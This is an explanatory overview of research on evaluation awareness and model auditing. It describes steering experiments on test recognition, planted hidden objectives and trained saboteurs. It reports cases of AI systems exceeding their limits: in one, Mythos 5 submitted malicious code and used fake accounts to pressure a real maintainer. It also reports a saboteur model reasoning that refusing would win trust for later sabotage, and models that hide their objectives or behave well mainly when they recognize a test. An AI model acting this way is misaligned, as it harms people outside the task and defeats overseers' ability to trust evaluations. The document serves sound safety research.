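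The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that corresponded to recognizing a test. They found some with a sparse autoencoder, including a feature for fake or suspicious content. They found others by comparing activations on pairs of sentences, such as one describing the assistant talking to a user and one describing it being tested. They then steered the model away from one direction at a time while it worked through the scenarios.

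| Test | Runs in which the unmodified model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial-crime prompts | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

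The most effective directions produced the 8–9% rate, while most of the others produced rates of 1–5% or zero. Steering by the same amount along ten random directions produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase.

If Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognized tests, we would expect suppressing that recognition to raise its misbehavior to roughly the rate of the older Sonnet 4. Misbehavior nearly reached that rate on the honeypots, but not on research sabotage. The financial-crime result is harder to interpret because the model rarely mentioned a test there even before suppression. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behavior depends partly on evaluation awareness. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more under the same suppression, sometimes more than Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model's behavior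 in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests.

The true effect could be larger or smaller than these figures. The model may still have recognized some tests after steering, in which case the experiment understates the effect. Steering can also put a model into an unnatural state, as Liu and Chen showed with their planted pathways. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about the deletion, which Anthropic says is unusual for natural misbehavior on such tests. The steering may have impaired its reasoning, or the chosen directions may have represented something about ethics as well as test recognition.

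Anthropic therefore also looked for the effect without steering. In 1,000 runs of the earlier version, the recognition features weakly predicted which runs would be misaligned, even among runs where the model never mentioned a test. This suggests that recognition has some effect on the model's behavior without steering, though it explains little of the variation between runs. This effect need not involve a strategy, because noticing a test might just remind the model of its principles.

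*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a related experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed passages in which it recognized a test, and less often when they inserted such passages. Both effects were partial, perhaps because deleting the written passages leaves other signs of recognition inside the model.

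### Rising recognition in newer models

The problem has become more common since then. Anthropic withheld the full results of one test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In all three of the suite's scenarios, the model often mentioned that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real usage, but that this had only modest effects on behavior so far.

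cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the figures for the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic has an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools connected test recognition to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

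cheema objects that these scores don't show whether recognition made the choices better or worse, or by how much. There is also reason to doubt the connection itself, given how rarely such tools identified causes in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues. A suppression experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5 would address both concerns.

A model can recognize a test and still misbehave. According to the overview *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark named its testers in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but took covert actions anyway.

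### Replaying an attack on real people

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into approving it. In its reasoning, it called the people it targeted "personas". According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

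In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. During long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's history. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

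After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Testing only the model's stated judgment would have missed this problem.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

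The newer Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in this experiment. Better training could explain this, but Opus 5.5 also suggested more often that it might be in an alignment test, and models that suggest this generally don't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement in newer models. The replay can't settle this because the researchers varied the evidence about the maintainer, not the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it recognized the simulation too often.

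Bad behavior in a recognized test is easier to interpret. Mythos 5 wrote that real people were simulated too, so that claim is a weak reason to dismiss an attack on a simulated target. It also gave poor reasons for the claim, such as treating a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such tools have these files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They recommend counting misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model seems aware of the simulation.

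Better simulations would help, but removing every clue is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was.

### Four teams look for a planted objective

Nobody knows the true objectives of a released model, so an audit that finds nothing wrong may have missed a hidden objective. Researchers can test an audit by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a model whose planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training.

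Researchers first trained a model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of those errors and trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

The model might just have learned 47 separate habits, so Marks and colleagues tested it on the other five errors. Separate habits would not explain the results. The model exploited those five errors too, as well as new ones that it read about in a news article within the prompt. It exploited the new errors more often when the article described the preferences of reward models than when it described those of other groups, such as mathematicians.

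Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective:

| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the objective through a sparse-autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found it by combining odd behaviors with sparse-autoencoder features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Got the model to reveal key terms, then planned to search the data for them | 10 |
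| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Did not find it | over 70 |

Team 3 found the documents slightly earlier by searching for fictional names. Marks and colleagues consider this an accident of how they generated the text, and they expect that searching for the key terms would have worked immediately.

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 documents in their pretraining sample. Team 3 had access to the weights but only prompted the model, so its advantage over Team 4 came largely from the data. Team 1 could also have used a simpler search by meaning instead of the sparse autoencoder. Team 4 could in principle have found the answer by asking the right questions, but it had too many hypotheses to check. For example, it couldn't rule out that developers had trained each odd behavior directly.

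The hours do not reliably rank the methods, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and experience. The organizers also had not planned to separate Teams 1 and 2. They divided the original team because one researcher solved the problem in 90 minutes, before most of the team had woken up.

### An audit of models that did not hide

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's audit. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and included two benign models for comparison. They did not train the saboteurs to conceal their actions.

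An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being one and each benign model less than 50%. In its scores and summary, the automated agent flagged only the most blatant of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging scores over thousands of them obscured the evidence. The benign models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the subtler saboteurs harder to pick out.

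Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging, but a method with only a 37% chance of catching each one would still catch all three 5% of the time. If the true rate were that low, a clean audit would multiply the odds that a new model is not an overt saboteur by only about 1.6, even with no false alarms.

One transcript also shows how a saboteur might pass. An employee pressed the model to release another AI system without authorization. In its reasoning, the model wrote that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later, and it included the question "Is this real or a test?" It then refused, which was the correct action, so only the written reasoning showed that it had considered sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a saboteur might behave well throughout any audit it recognized.

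### Whether planted objectives resemble natural ones

Success on planted objectives may not carry over to objectives that arise during ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned to have unusual properties, such as a false belief about baking or a tendency to give risky financial advice. The method compares each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web text. Researchers then translate the average difference into words, or add it to the model's activations and see what the model writes. For the baking model, this produced cooking terms and recipes.

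An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only prompt the models, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details. The traces seem to come from overfitting to training examples that all share a theme. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them, although some models then learned the intended property less well. An auditing tool could therefore do well on planted objectives by detecting narrow fine-tuning, but fail on an objective that came from many weak influences spread through training.

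The two auditing studies have similar problems. The reward-model documents stated the key facts outright, which made the training data unusually informative. But Marks and colleagues also trained their model to keep a secret, which may have made it unrealistically difficult to question. When one of the saboteurs was given the opening "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. Treutlein and colleagues suggest this may have been a side effect of their training method.

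Planted objectives are still useful despite these problems. If an audit fails to find one that left obvious traces, testers have little reason to trust it to find a subtler one. Researchers could estimate an audit's success rate on harder cases by mixing the data that plants the objective into a large amount of ordinary training data and repeating the audit.

### Access that could separate good conduct from test recognition

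To distinguish a model that behaves well from one that merely recognizes tests, a tester needs to change what the model takes the situation to be while keeping the task the same. Different kinds of access make this possible to different degrees:

| Access | What a tester can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Make scenarios more realistic and see whether behavior gets worse | The model may recognize a test without mentioning it |
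| Complete written reasoning | Remove or insert passages about testing | Recognition may remain in the activations |
| Activations | Suppress or strengthen recognition directly | Steering may be incomplete or have side effects |
| Training data and earlier versions | Look for training that rewarded recognition, and see when behavior changed | The data may not state the objective anywhere |
| Records of real use | Compare behavior on similar tasks in tests and in deployment | Serious opportunities for harm are rare |

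Santos-Grueiro recommends adding internal states to the evidence because two models that act alike in a test may still differ internally, as He and colleagues' feedback network and one-way chain did. But a difference in activations between tests and real use isn't evidence of bad intentions. A model can recognize a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so testers need to measure how recognizing the test affects its actions.

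Testers with access to a model's activations can run the most direct experiment, which is to suppress test recognition in obvious tests and, ideally, also strengthen it in realistic tasks. If misbehavior stays equally rare in both cases, recognition is less likely to explain the good behavior. Testers should first try the procedure on a model they have trained to behave well only when it recognizes a test. If suppressing recognition doesn't make that model misbehave, the same result in another model is weak evidence that its good behavior is independent of recognition. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that future work build saboteur models that recognize evaluations, and such models could serve as this control.
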